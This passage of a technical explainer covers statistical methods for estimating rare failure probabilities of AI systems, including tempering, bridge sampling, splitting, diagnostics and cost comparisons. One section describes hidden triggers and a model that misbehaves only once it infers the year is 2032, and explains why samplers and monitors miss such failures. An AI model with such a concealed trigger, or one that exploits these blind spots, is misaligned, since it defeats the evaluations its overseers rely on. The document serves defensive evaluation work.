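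With 1,000 independent samples at each β, the relative error is about 7.8%. An error of 10% requires about 610 independent samples at each of the seven values of β, or about 4,300 in total. Because the samples must be independent, producing them by MCMC takes many more model runs.

The bridge estimate is only slightly more precise here than the product of mean weights, which had a relative variance of about 7/N. The gain is small because the adaptive schedule already keeps neighbouring distributions close, and because counting failures adds 2/N to the relative variance of both estimates. Most of the remaining error comes from the last two steps, where the overlap is lowest. In the fifth step, for example, the bridge reduces the relative variance of the ratio from 2.7/N with one-sided weights to 0.86/N, but part of this reduction is lost because neighbouring ratios share samples.

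When s is at least 1/3, Sinha and colleagues also give a simpler upper bound of 2KD/N, where D is the largest value of 1/G² between neighbours. For the toy schedule this is about 18/N, roughly three times the calculated error. The correction for the shared samples can add at most 2/N to the bound.

The paper's synthetic experiment used 1,000 samples, at most eleven steps and α = 0.3. The mean-weight rule keeps G² at or above α, so D is at most 3.3 and the bound on the relative mean-square error is about 0.073. The measured error without flows was 0.051, which agrees with the theory, although ten runs are too few for a strict test and the chains were only ten moves long.

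### Splitting fractions

With hard score levels, bridge sampling gives the same estimate as the product of splitting fractions. The weights are all 0 or 1, so the numerator of the geometric estimate is the fraction of old samples that reach the new level. The denominator is exactly 1 because every sample at the new level has weight 1. The optimal bridge gives the same answer. The new samples therefore provide no information about the ratio just estimated.

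Proposition 1 does not apply to hard levels, because it assumes that neighbouring densities are positive in the same places. For the six levels of the toy problem, it would give a relative variance of 108/N, twice the correct value of 54/N, because the formula assigns as much error to the denominators, which are constant, as to the numerators.

### Thermodynamic integration

Another approach from physics avoids ratios altogether. Differentiating the logarithm of Z(β) gives

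d ln Z(β)/dβ = −E_β[d(x)],

where E_β is an average over the tempered distribution. The logarithm of Z(β_K) is therefore minus the area under the curve of mean shortfall, from β = 0 to β_K. Gelman and Meng show that this method, thermodynamic integration, is the limit of bridge sampling as the number of intermediate distributions grows without bound.

Thermodynamic integration averages the shortfalls themselves, so no single sample can dominate because of a large exponential weight. But with a finite number of β values, the evaluator has to estimate the area under the mean-shortfall curve between them. In the toy schedule, the mean shortfall falls slowly from 12.8 to 10.0 over the first four steps, then drops to 5.3 and 1.3. Joining these points with straight lines overestimates the area in the last step, where the curve bends most. This makes the estimate of Z(β_K) 13% too low even with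 exact averages at every β, whereas the bridge identity is exact for any spacing.

More β values near the end would reduce this error. Gelman and Meng also describe drawing β at random from a known distribution and weighting each shortfall accordingly, which gives an unbiased estimate of ln Z. Sinha and colleagues chose bridge sampling partly because a continuous path is hard to combine with a schedule the sampler sets as it goes.

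## Checking an estimate and detecting missed failures

A single run of the procedure gives little indication of how far its estimate is from the true failure probability. The error formula in the previous section assumes independent samples, which Markov chains do not produce, so the evaluator has to measure the error from the runs themselves.

### Repeating the whole procedure

The most reliable error bar comes from rerunning the whole procedure, including the choice of temperature schedule, several times with new random numbers. The spread of the results then reflects every source of random error.

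The evaluator should compute the interval on ln p̂ and then convert it back. The estimate is a product of ratios, so its errors multiply, and on a logarithmic scale they add. Suppose five runs give 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 4.1, all times 10⁻⁶. The usual 95% interval for their mean runs from −0.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, which includes impossible negative values. The same calculation on the logarithms gives 0.19 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁶.

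Averaging logarithms gives less weight to the high estimates, which lowers the combined estimate. The five runs have a mean of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, but their average logarithm corresponds to 0.83 × 10⁻⁶. If the estimator is unbiased, p̂ averages to p, while ln p̂ averages to roughly ln p minus half the variance of ln p̂. When ln p̂ has a standard deviation of 0.3, this gap is about 5%. In the five runs, the standard deviation is 1.2 and the gap is about a factor of two, so the evaluator needs longer runs before the interval is reliable.

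Because averaging does not remove the bias from an adaptive schedule, a few large repeats are better than many small ones.

### Resampling whole chains

When repeating the whole procedure takes too much computation, the evaluator can estimate the error from the chains of a single run. Dorman and colleagues use the bootstrap. From the run's M chains, they draw M whole chains with replacement, so some may be repeated and others left out, and recompute the final estimate. They do this 100 times, and the spread of the estimates gives a 96% interval. They also repeat the burn-in and convergence filtering each time, so the interval includes the effect of those choices.

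Drawing whole chains preserves the correlation between a chain's samples at successive levels of bias. Samplers that resample between temperatures need full repeated runs instead, because their final samples share ancestors and so don't form independent chains.

Ten chains is also a small sample for a bootstrap. If the estimate were a simple average of ten normally distributed values, a nominal 96% bootstrap interval would contain the true value only about 92% of the time.

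Drawing single states with replacement would be much worse, because it treats correlated states as independent. Suppose the correlation between two states k steps apart is ρᵏ. Then N steps are worth only

N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent draws. With ρ = 0.98, a chain of 40,000 steps is worth about 400. If a third of its states are failures, the formula for independent draws gives the failure share a relative error of 0.7%, but the real error is about 7%. The interval is ten times too narrow.

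### Checking the chains

The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. For several chains of L steps each at the same β, let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chain averages. The statistic is

(L − 1)/L + V/W.

The statistic approaches 1 when the chains agree. If the scores within each chain have a variance of 4 and the chain averages have a variance of 0.8, it is 1.2. Dorman and colleagues discard all the samples at any bias where the statistic reaches 1.1, so they would discard these.

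This cutoff is not very strict. If each chain is equivalent to n independent draws, V is about W/n and the statistic is about 1 + 1/n. A value of 1.1 therefore means that each chain is equivalent to about ten independent draws. Many software packages report the square root of the statistic, for which a cutoff of 1.1 corresponds to about five draws.

The evaluator should also compute the statistic for quantities other than the score. In Sinha and colleagues' two-corner problem, the scores follow the same distribution in both corners. If half the chains are stuck in each corner, the statistic is close to 1 for the score but very large for x₁. For text, useful quantities include the first few tokens and the kind of failure.

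Effective sample size measures how much information the chains contain in total. A value in the tens is a bad sign, as is a sudden drop from one β to the next. If the sampler copies cases between temperatures, the evaluator should also trace the final samples back to their ancestors. A thousand failures that all descend from three early cases contain little information about how the probability is split among different kinds of failure.

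### Checking the estimate

Once the chains look sound, the evaluator checks whether neighbouring distributions overlap enough to estimate their ratios. For MBAR, Dorman and colleagues compute a matrix with one entry for each pair of distributions. Each entry is the average probability that a sample from one distribution came from the other, given its score and the sample counts. They require at least 0.03 between neighbours, a cutoff from earlier work on molecular simulation. In the bridge example with four samples at each end, this probability was 0.346.

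The overlap check fails if the overlap matrix splits into separate blocks, with entries near zero between them. The ratio across the gap then depends on a few unusual samples. Discarding a β that failed the Gelman–Rubin check can create such a gap, so the overlap check has to come after that step. Running more chains at values of β inside the gap fixes the problem, and the existing samples remain usable.

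Doubling the chain length tests whether the chains have run long enough. The evaluator compares the estimate from the full chains with the one from their first halves. If the chains have converged and the halves are nearly independent, the difference has the same standard error as the full estimate. The chains fail the test if the difference exceeds about two standard errors or if the estimates drift in the same direction at several values of β. As described earlier, Dorman and colleagues often found differences close to the half-width of their 96% interval. Random error alone would produce a difference that large only about 4% of the time, so the chains were probably too short.

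Plain sampling provides an independent check on tempering at milder thresholds, where failures are common enough to count. In the toy problem, a score of at least 9.21 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, and a million plain draws estimate it with a relative error of 10%. If tempering gave 6 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 8%, the natural logarithms of the two estimates would differ by 0.51, or four times their combined standard error. One of the estimates would have to be wrong, more likely the one from tempering, because plain sampling has fewer ways to fail.

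Dorman and colleagues repeated their analysis on four other prompts. On one of them, plain sampling reached further into one of the tails than tempering did. They suggest that this prompt needed a different schedule.

The most demanding check is to estimate an event whose probability the evaluator already knows. Yang and colleagues devised a convenient family of such events, in which a chosen token v appears anywhere in the output. For each ordinary output, they add up

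P(v | y₁…y_(ℓ−1)) × 1{v has not yet appeared}

over every position ℓ. The first appearance of v can occur at only one position, so the average of this sum is exactly the probability that v appears. If the model gives v a probability of 10⁻⁸ at each of 50 positions, the sum is 5 × 10⁻⁷, even though v never appeared. Every output therefore contributes to the estimate, and the same outputs provide an estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

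For the rarest events reported, with probabilities near 10⁻⁹, this gave reference values with a standard error of 0.74% for GPT-2 Small and 1.32% for Google's Gemma-2. Counting failures in random inputs is far less precise. Wu and Hilton's benchmark used 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion. Parulekar and Liu point out that an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in that many inputs, which gives a standard error of 48%.

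The evaluator runs the sampler on a token event similar in rarity and output length to the real failure, without giving it the event's known probability, and then compares the estimate with that probability. Yang and colleagues applied this test to Dorman and colleagues' sampler and found that it was accurate for moderately rare tokens but never produced a token with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

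### A failure region that no chain enters

All these checks use cases the sampler visited, so they can miss a kind of failure it never reached. Suppose each case in the toy problem also has a hidden trigger with probability 3 × 10⁻⁶, independent of x. A case with the trigger always fails, so it gets the threshold score. The true failure probability is now 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the trigger causes three quarters of the failures. Suppose the sampler's moves change x but never add or remove the trigger. This might happen when the trigger is in the opening words of a text and the chain changes only the ending.

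A run that starts from 1,000 ordinary cases has a 0.3% chance of including the trigger. The other 99.7% of runs give the answer to the original toy problem, about 10⁻⁶. With independent samples, the 95% interval for this estimate is 0.86 to 1.17 × 10⁻⁶, and the true value is almost 18 standard errors above the estimate. If the run is repeated ten times, there is a 97% chance that all ten miss the trigger and give similar estimates.

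| Check | Result when no sample has the trigger |
|---|---|
| Gelman–Rubin statistic | Close to 1 at every β |
| Effective sample size | The same as without a trigger |
| Overlap between neighbours | The same as without a trigger |
| Doubling the chain length | No systematic change |
| Plain sampling at a score of 9.21 | A 3% difference, which takes over 40 million draws to detect |
| Events of known probability | Correct, if the score leads toward them |

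Forty million plain draws would contain about 160 failures, enough to measure p without tempering. Even a million would probably raise suspicion, since they would contain about four failures instead of the one that the estimate implies. Plain sampling can therefore reveal the error, but only with around 1/p runs, which tempering is meant to avoid.

The estimator can still be unbiased. In the 0.3% of runs that start with the trigger, the sampler copies that case repeatedly and the estimate is about 10⁻³, which is 250 times too high. The average estimate over all runs is 4 × 10⁻⁶, the true probability.

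Importance sampling can fail in the same way. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that when a proposal misses one of the dominating points (the locally most probable failures, around which most of the failure probability lies), the estimate can be systematically too low without this showing in the error measured from the samples. Yang and colleagues show the same effect in a small example where the proposal favours one side of the failure region. Most batches miss the other side, so the measured unevenness of the weights is far below its true value. A high effective sample size therefore doesn't rule out large missing regions.

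A guarantee against this error requires an assumption about the shape of the failure region. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) assumes that a failing case still fails when any of its inputs increases. Under this assumption, its method avoids undetected underestimates, although splitting can produce them. The assumption might be reasonable for wind speed and the load on a bridge, but it doesn't carry over to prompts because words have no natural order from low to high.

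Failures found by other means can show that an estimate is too low. If a red-teamer discovered the trigger in the example, the trigger's probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶ would exceed the estimate of 10⁻⁶. For a language model with a fixed prompt, the evaluator can add up the model's probabilities for all distinct known failing outputs. The total is a lower bound on p, but for long outputs it is usually far too small to be useful.

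### Failures that no score leads toward

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk about research at the Alignment Research Center, describes a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on the news articles it reads, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit. A cryptographic hash function, which converts any input into a string of apparently random bits, is a more extreme case. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows an efficient way to find an input that produces a chosen result, such as a long run of zeros.

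Suppose a model fails only when the hash of its input starts with 20 zero bits, which happens with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶. Tempering on the number of leading zeros has no advantage over plain sampling here, even though this score takes many values and each extra zero halves the probability. Changing a single character of the input produces an unrelated hash, so an input with 19 leading zeros is no closer to failure than one with none. From either input, a new proposal succeeds about once in a million attempts.

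With this score, the evaluator would at least see the acceptance rate fall sharply as β rises. Someone who didn't know about the hash would choose a different score, such as a classifier's rating of how harmful the reply is. The chains could then mix well and measure the model's other failures accurately, while the estimate left out the hash failures.

A person who could read the rule inside the model would know the failure probability without finding a failing input. For this reason, Hilton argues for estimators that use a model's internal structure. If three neurons each responded to a different sign that the year was 2032, such an estimator might detect that the model would fail when all three were active, even if no available input activated them together. These estimators are still a research goal, so an evaluator who uses tempering today should describe the result as the probability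 of the failures that the sampler could reach.

### Scoring accuracy across many orders of magnitude

When the true probabilities are known, an evaluator can compare estimators by their errors, but the ranking depends heavily on how the evaluator scores those errors. Let m = p̂/p be the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one, so that m = 10 means the estimate is ten times the true probability.

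The relative mean-square error is the average of (m − 1)² over repeated runs, where m is the estimate divided by the true failure probability. An estimate ten times too high has a squared relative error of 81, while an underestimate has at most 1, even if the estimate is zero.

Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss,

1/m + ln m − 1,

which penalises underestimates more heavily. It is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite values, they first adjust each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in real use.

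Yang and colleagues propose the quantile log error, which is the 95th percentile of |log₁₀ m| over repeated runs, where m is the ratio of the estimate to the true probability. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

Parulekar and Liu propose the shifted-power Bregman loss,

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

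where the integral runs from the true probability p to the estimate p̂. The constant α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor have nearly equal losses, and a larger α penalises underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. A small positive ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. An optional extra weight can make errors on the rarest events count for more.

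The table applies the four measures to five imaginary estimators of a probability of 10⁻⁶. The last column uses α = 1.5 and ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the values in Parulekar and Liu's main symmetric comparison.

| Estimator | Relative mean-square error | Mean Itakura–Saito loss | Quantile log error | Mean shifted-power loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten times too high | 81 | 1.4 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Always ten times too low | 0.81 | 6.7 | 1 | 3.0 |
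| Always zero | 1 | infinite | infinite | 1,065 |
| Exact in 99% of runs, 100 times too high in 1% | 98 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Exact in 96% of runs, zero in 4% | 0.04 | infinite | 0 | 43 |

Relative mean-square error ranks an estimator that always reports zero above one that is exact in 99% of runs and overestimates in the rest. The Itakura–Saito loss ranks the estimator with rare overestimates first, but it cannot distinguish an estimator that is usually exact and sometimes reports zero from one that always reports zero. The quantile log error ignores the worst 5% of runs, so it gives both mostly exact estimators a perfect score.

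Relative mean-square error is also hard to measure. For the estimator that is 100 times too high in 1% of runs, a test with 50 repeats has a 61% chance of including none of those runs, in which case the measured error is 0. If the test includes exactly one, the measured error is 196, twice the true value.

Yang and colleagues saw this kind of reversal in practice with the token "TheNitrome", which had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. Their estimates for it were the worst of all the tokens in the comparison, widely scattered and mostly too low. Yet measured by relative mean-square error, the improvement over plain sampling was larger for this token than for any other. Plain sampling with 512 runs has a relative mean-square error of about 20 million at that probability, so a method that always reported zero would appear to be 20 million times better.

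The choice of α can also change which method scores best. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, their splitting method did at least as well as its closest competitor at α = 1.5, but the competitor, which tends to overestimate, scored better at α = 2. They found that the rankings stayed stable as ε varied over four orders of magnitude, but ε strongly affects the penalty for reporting zero. With the value in the table, the penalty is 1,065 for a one-in-a-million event but only about 30 for a one-in-a-billion event, so zeros reported for the less rare events can account for most of the average loss.

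For a safety decision, the quantile log error is the easiest of these measures to interpret, but the evaluator should also report how often the estimate was zero and how often it was more than ten times too low.

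## Cost compared with plain sampling

Tempering needs far fewer samples than plain sampling when failures are rare, but each of its samples takes many runs of the model. A fair comparison includes every run, even those for rejected moves.

### Counting model runs

The sampler starts with N draws from the base distribution, which take one run each. At each of the K steps, every sample then makes T moves, and each move needs one run to score the proposed case. The total is

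N(1 + KT)

runs. Warping with normalising flows adds two runs per sample at each step, or 2KN in total. With 1,000 samples, 11 steps and 8 moves, the sampler makes 89,000 runs for the moves and initial draws and 22,000 for the warping.

In the toy problem, the bridge estimate needed about 611 samples at each β for an error of 10%. With six steps and ten moves per step, each sample takes 61 runs, or about 37,000 in total. Plain sampling needs 10⁸ runs, about 2,700 times as many. Without the correction for samples shared between the last ratio and the failure count, the total for the bridge estimate would be about 33,000 runs.

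The table repeats this calculation for other thresholds in the toy problem, again with α = 0.1 and s = 1/3. It assumes that T moves are enough to make the samples independent.

| Failure probability | Steps | Samples for 10% error | Runs with T = 10 | Runs with T = 1,000 | Runs for plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2 | 427 | 9,000 | 850,000 | 9,900 |
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 495 | 15,000 | 1.5 million | 99,900 |
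| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 611 | 37,000 | 3.7 million | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 685 | 62,000 | 6.2 million | 10¹¹ |

With ten moves per step, tempering and plain sampling take about the same amount of computation at a failure probability of 1 in 100. If the chains need 1,000 moves per step, the amounts are equal at a probability between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, and plain sampling takes only 27 times as much computation as tempering at 10⁻⁶. At about 27,000 moves per step, tempering has no advantage even at 10⁻⁶.

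### Why the cost grows slowly as failures become rarer

Both methods become more precise with more samples, so a useful measure of efficiency is the relative variance multiplied by the number of runs. The sample size cancels, and a lower value is better. For plain sampling the product is

(1 − p)/(pN) × N ≈ 1/p.

For tempering, the simple bound from Proposition 1 gives a relative variance of at most 2KD/N, where D is the largest value of 1/G² between neighbouring distributions. Multiplying by roughly NKT runs gives 2DTK². Since K is about ln p/ln α, the product is at most about

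2DT (ln p / ln α)².

When p falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, this expression grows by a factor of four, while 1/p grows by a factor of 1,000. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the advantage over plain sampling grows in proportion to 1/(p (ln p)²).

When the failure probability in the toy problem falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹, the number of runs grows only fourfold, while the bound, which scales with the squared logarithm of the probability, grows ninefold. The number grows more slowly because the early steps add almost no error.

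The same bound can be used to choose α. The mean-weight rule keeps D at or below 1/α, so in the worst case the product is proportional to 1/(α(ln α)²). This is smallest at α = e⁻², or about 0.135. The worst case is only 2% higher at α = 0.1 and 25% higher at 0.3, but 2.5 times as high at 0.01.

The argument depends on T and D staying constant as failures become rarer. The adaptive schedule limits D only if the samples represent each distribution well, which depends on how well the chains mix. Holding T constant assumes that a chain near the failures mixes as quickly as one among ordinary cases. If the required number of moves, T, grows in proportion to the number of steps, the computation required grows with the cube of ln p. If isolated groups of failures trap the chains, T can grow much faster.

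### The neural bridge sampling experiments

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on six problems. In the rocket tests, 100 random numbers describe the wind during a 20-second landing. The first rocket's boosters can correct its course with 15% of the main engine's thrust, and the second's with 10%. The racing tests compare two neural-network drivers, AttentionAgent and WorldModel, on tracks that the simulator generates from 24 random numbers.

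| Problem | Random inputs | Failure | Reference probability | Runs per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2 | Score of 3 or more | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 111,000 |
| MountainCar | 2 | Reward of 90 or less | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 101,000 |
| Rocket 1 | 100 | Landing 15 metres or more off centre | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 |
| Rocket 2 | 100 | Landing 15 metres or more off centre | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 71,000 |
| AttentionAgent | 24 | Reward of 150 or less | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 |
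| WorldModel | 24 | Reward of 150 or less | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 101,000 |

These run counts come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives a range of 50,000 to 100,000.

The failure probability for the synthetic problem can be calculated directly from the normal distribution. For MountainCar and the rockets, the researchers used 50 million plain runs as a reference. They used only 2 million for the racing problems, which are much slower to simulate. At the rates in the table, 2 million runs contain about 50 failures for AttentionAgent and 19 for WorldModel, so the reference values have standard errors of about 14% and 23%. The researchers therefore reported only the spread of the estimates for these two problems, not their bias.

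The next table gives the relative mean-square error of each method over ten trials with the same budget. The first column of numbers is the expected error of plain sampling, (1 − p)/(pN), if it uses the whole budget.

| Problem | Plain, expected | Plain, measured | Splitting | Tempering without flows | Tempering with flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2.5 | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
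| MountainCar | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Rocket 1 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket 2 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| AttentionAgent | 0.44 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| WorldModel | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Tempering with flows had the lowest error on every problem. Compared with the expected error of plain sampling, it was about 490 times as efficient on the synthetic problem, 47 times on the first rocket, and between 2 and 9 times on the other four. The synthetic result probably overstates the method's efficiency, because the researchers used that problem to tune its settings.

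Ten trials are too few to measure these errors well. The measured error of plain sampling ranges from 0.4 to 2.5 times its expected value, so a twofold difference between two methods in the table could easily be chance.

The more precise estimates could still change a design decision. The researchers wanted to know whether each rocket failed more than once in 100,000 landings. Plain sampling was precise enough to determine this for the second rocket but not the first, while tempering with flows determined it for both. The two racing drivers had similar average rewards, 903 and 899, but AttentionAgent's rate of very low rewards was more than twice WorldModel's. With its limited budget, plain sampling could not distinguish the two drivers at rewards below 160.

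### Where the advantage disappears

On the synthetic problem, plain sampling was more efficient than all the adaptive methods when the failure probability was above about 10⁻³. At that level, 100,000 plain runs estimate the probability to within 10%. The adaptive methods use most of their runs for moves, which help little when so few steps separate ordinary cases from failures.

Sinha and colleagues report that splitting and tempering without flows did worse than plain sampling on MountainCar because their chains mixed poorly. But plain sampling was probably lucky, since its measured error was 0.24 and its expected error was 0.62. On average, both methods may have been slightly better than plain sampling, but they lost almost all of the advantage they had on the synthetic problem, where splitting reduced the expected error by a factor of about 150.

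The AttentionAgent results are stronger evidence that an adaptive method can waste computation. Splitting and tempering without flows had errors about twice the 0.44 expected from plain sampling.

The comparison also counts only simulator runs, not the computation needed to train the flows. That computation hardly matters when a run takes a minute, but the MountainCar controller has only 337 parameters and needs fewer than 115 time steps per run, so training ten flows could plausibly take longer than the simulations. For a model this small, the evaluator should compare total computing time as well.

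### The reviewers' objections

In the published NeurIPS reviews of Sinha and colleagues' paper, the reviewers disagreed about the value of its guarantees. One checked the proofs and found them correct. Another called the guarantees weak and wrote, "Please don't deploy this algorithm on any safety critical procedures," but still raised the paper's score because the application was interesting.

The critical reviewer's main concern was that the shortfall has a kink at the failure threshold, where its gradient jumps to zero. The reviewer argued that this violates the smoothness and reversibility that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs. The objection about reversibility seems mistaken. Even with the kink, each move preserves volume and reversing the velocity retraces it, so the usual acceptance test remains valid. The kink can make the chain reject more moves, but it doesn't change the distribution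 that the chain samples.

The same reviewer thought 50 million reference runs might be too few for complicated simulators, and asked for a test on a simple problem with a known answer. The synthetic problem partly meets this request, because its probability has an exact formula. The concern is justified for the racing problems, which had only 2 million reference runs.

A third reviewer asked how tight the error bound was and how it compared with the experiments. For tempering without flows, the bound is between 0.05 and 0.07 on all six problems. The measured error was below the bound on the synthetic problem and both rockets, but about six times the bound on MountainCar and 12 to 15 times on the racing problems. Having only ten trials doesn't explain gaps this large. Most likely, the chains were too short to produce the independent samples the theory assumes.

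An error bar computed from Proposition 1 could therefore be much too narrow on a hard problem. Repeating the whole run, as described in the previous section, would show the larger spread.

### Tests on image classifiers

Tests on image classifiers provide more evidence about how many moves a sampler needs. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used splitting to estimate how often random changes to an input cause a network to fail. They first tested it on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which can prove whether any failing input exists, had already shown that failures were possible for 172 of 500 safety properties of this network and impossible for the other 328.

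Splitting classified all 500 correctly, while plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws missed the eight rarest kinds of failure. A splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Each splitting run used 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves per level, so estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ would take about 60 million evaluations. Plain sampling also performs well here, since 10¹⁰ draws can measure a probability of 10⁻⁸ to within 10%, so an evaluator might not need a more complicated method for a network this small.

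When failure is impossible, splitting would keep raising the level forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. This minimum also limits the amount of computation. In one experiment it was e⁻²⁵⁰, which splitting would reach after about 109 levels if a tenth of the samples passed each one.

On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, chains of 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and chains of 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs with about four times as many input values, needed longer chains for similar accuracy. For a network with about 2 million parameters, each splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, while 5 million plain draws took about an hour. The two methods' estimates agreed where failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

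Gradients can greatly reduce the number of moves needed. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) used the tempered distributions described here, but estimated the ratios with mean weights instead of a bridge. On an MNIST problem with a failure probability of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, Hamiltonian moves, which use gradients, needed about 10 repetitions per step, while splitting with random moves needed at least 500 to reach the same answer. With fewer moves, splitting gave estimates that were far too low. Cutting the number of moves to save computation may therefore make a model look safer than it is.

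Their experiment also separates the effects of gradients and smooth weighting, which the neural bridge sampling experiments could not do. A version that used tempering with random moves also underestimated the probability on the hardest MNIST problem and on MobileNetV2, a network that classifies photographs, so smooth weighting alone did not solve the mixing problem. On a simple linear problem with a probability of 10⁻⁶, the advantage of gradients disappeared at larger budgets, but it remained clear at 10⁻¹².

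Tit and colleagues count each gradient as two calls to the model, whereas Sinha and colleagues count the score and its gradient together as one. Counting each gradient as two calls would at least double the calls per move in the toy problem, but the total would still be much lower if gradients reduced 500 moves to 10. Tit and colleagues took their reference value for MNIST from a longer run of their own gradient method. The best evidence for that value is that splitting, which uses different moves, eventually gave the same answer.

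### Testing against a limit instead of estimating

An evaluator who only needs to know whether p is below some limit can use fewer runs. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) presents a form of splitting for this purpose. The method repeatedly replaces the lowest-scoring sample with a copy of another, then moves the copy t times while keeping its score above that of the sample it replaced. The process stops if it finds a failure, and the model passes if none appears within a set number of replacements.

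With two samples and a failure probability limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the test allows 56 replacements, which take about 2,800 runs at 50 moves each. A model exactly at the limit has a 10% chance of passing. Plain sampling would need about 23 billion runs without a failure to give the same assurance.

The test saves computation by giving up precision. By the same theory, a model with a failure probability of 10⁻¹², a hundred times below the limit, would still fail the test about half the time. The 10% guarantee also assumes that the moves produce an independent sample. The team's later MNIST experiments, where splitting needed 500 moves or more, suggest that 50 moves could be too few for images.

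### Tests on driving systems

Driving systems are harder to evaluate because a failure develops over a sequence of events. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) tested splitting on a simulated driving system, with a separate failure score for each traffic rule. Plain sampling gave a reasonable estimate for the rule broken most often and an estimate of zero for the others. Splitting was the most accurate method overall when compared with the results of 100,000 plain simulations.

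One importance-sampling method in this test learned its proposal distribution from the failures it had found. As training continued, it produced more failures, but its estimate of their probability fell. The researchers suggest that it had concentrated on a small set of unlikely failures. Finding more failures is therefore poor evidence that a sampler is working. The experiment doesn't show how much computation splitting saves, because the researchers left a comparison with equal compute budgets to future work.

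*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses a proposal distribution that depends on the system's current state. On four systems that make decisions in sequence, its estimates were more accurate than those from plain sampling and from existing importance-sampling methods.

### When to use plain sampling

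Let V be the relative variance of the tempered estimate multiplied by N. Both methods need four times as many runs to halve their error, so the better choice doesn't depend on the accuracy the evaluator wants. Plain sampling needs fewer runs when

1/p < V(1 + KT).

In the toy problem with p = 10⁻⁶, V is about 6. With T = 10, the right-hand side is about 370, far below the 1/p of 1,000,000. On AttentionAgent, tempering without flows had a V of about 900, and each sample took 91 runs. The right-hand side is then about 82,000, which exceeds the 1/p of 40,000, so plain sampling was the better choice even though failures were rare. An evaluator can estimate V from a few small repeats of the whole procedure and use the running estimate for p.

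Plain sampling is also easier to run in parallel because its runs are independent, so 10,000 processors finish almost 10,000 times sooner than one. A tempered chain has to finish each move before starting the next, so the procedure takes at least 1 + KT runs one after another, however many processors are available. Suppose that p is 10⁻⁴, each run takes a minute and the evaluator has 10,000 processors. Plain sampling then reaches 10% accuracy in 100 minutes, while tempering with four steps and 1,000 moves per step takes nearly three days.

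Splitting usually has more levels than tempering has steps, so it takes even longer. In the synthetic experiment, with ten moves per level, it needed about 1,200 runs in sequence.

When the definition of failure is uncertain, plain sampling has the further advantages that it needs no graded score and that the evaluator can use the same runs to measure several kinds of failure. If a person or another model has to judge each case, the comparison should also count those judgements. When failures are too rare for plain sampling but the simulator outputs only pass or fail, tempering has no graded score to guide it. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) mentions that population-based importance sampling, which repeatedly adjusts its proposals, works with such outcomes.

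An evaluator who is unsure which method to use can begin with plain sampling, since tempering needs draws from the base distribution anyway. If about 100 of the draws fail, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 10%. If few or none fail, the evaluator can use the draws' scores to set the first step of the temperature schedule.

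## When a learned classifier decides what counts as failure

When a classifier supplies the failure score, tempering estimates how often the classifier flags a case. This rate can differ greatly from the model's failure rate, even if the classifier is very accurate on an ordinary test set.

Suppose a model produces a harmful output once in a million runs. The classifier flags 90% of harmful outputs (its detection rate) and 1 in 10,000 harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). The rate at which it flags outputs is then

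p_flag = 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ × (1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

The flagged rate is about 100 times the true failure probability, and only 0.89% of the flagged outputs are harmful. A tempering run with perfect mixing would return 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ with narrow error bars. The earlier checks on chains and overlap would still pass, because the sampler estimated the flagged rate correctly.

For half of the flagged outputs to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9 × 10⁻⁶. By the 3/N rule, confirming that rate would require testing about 3.3 million harmless outputs without a false alarm.

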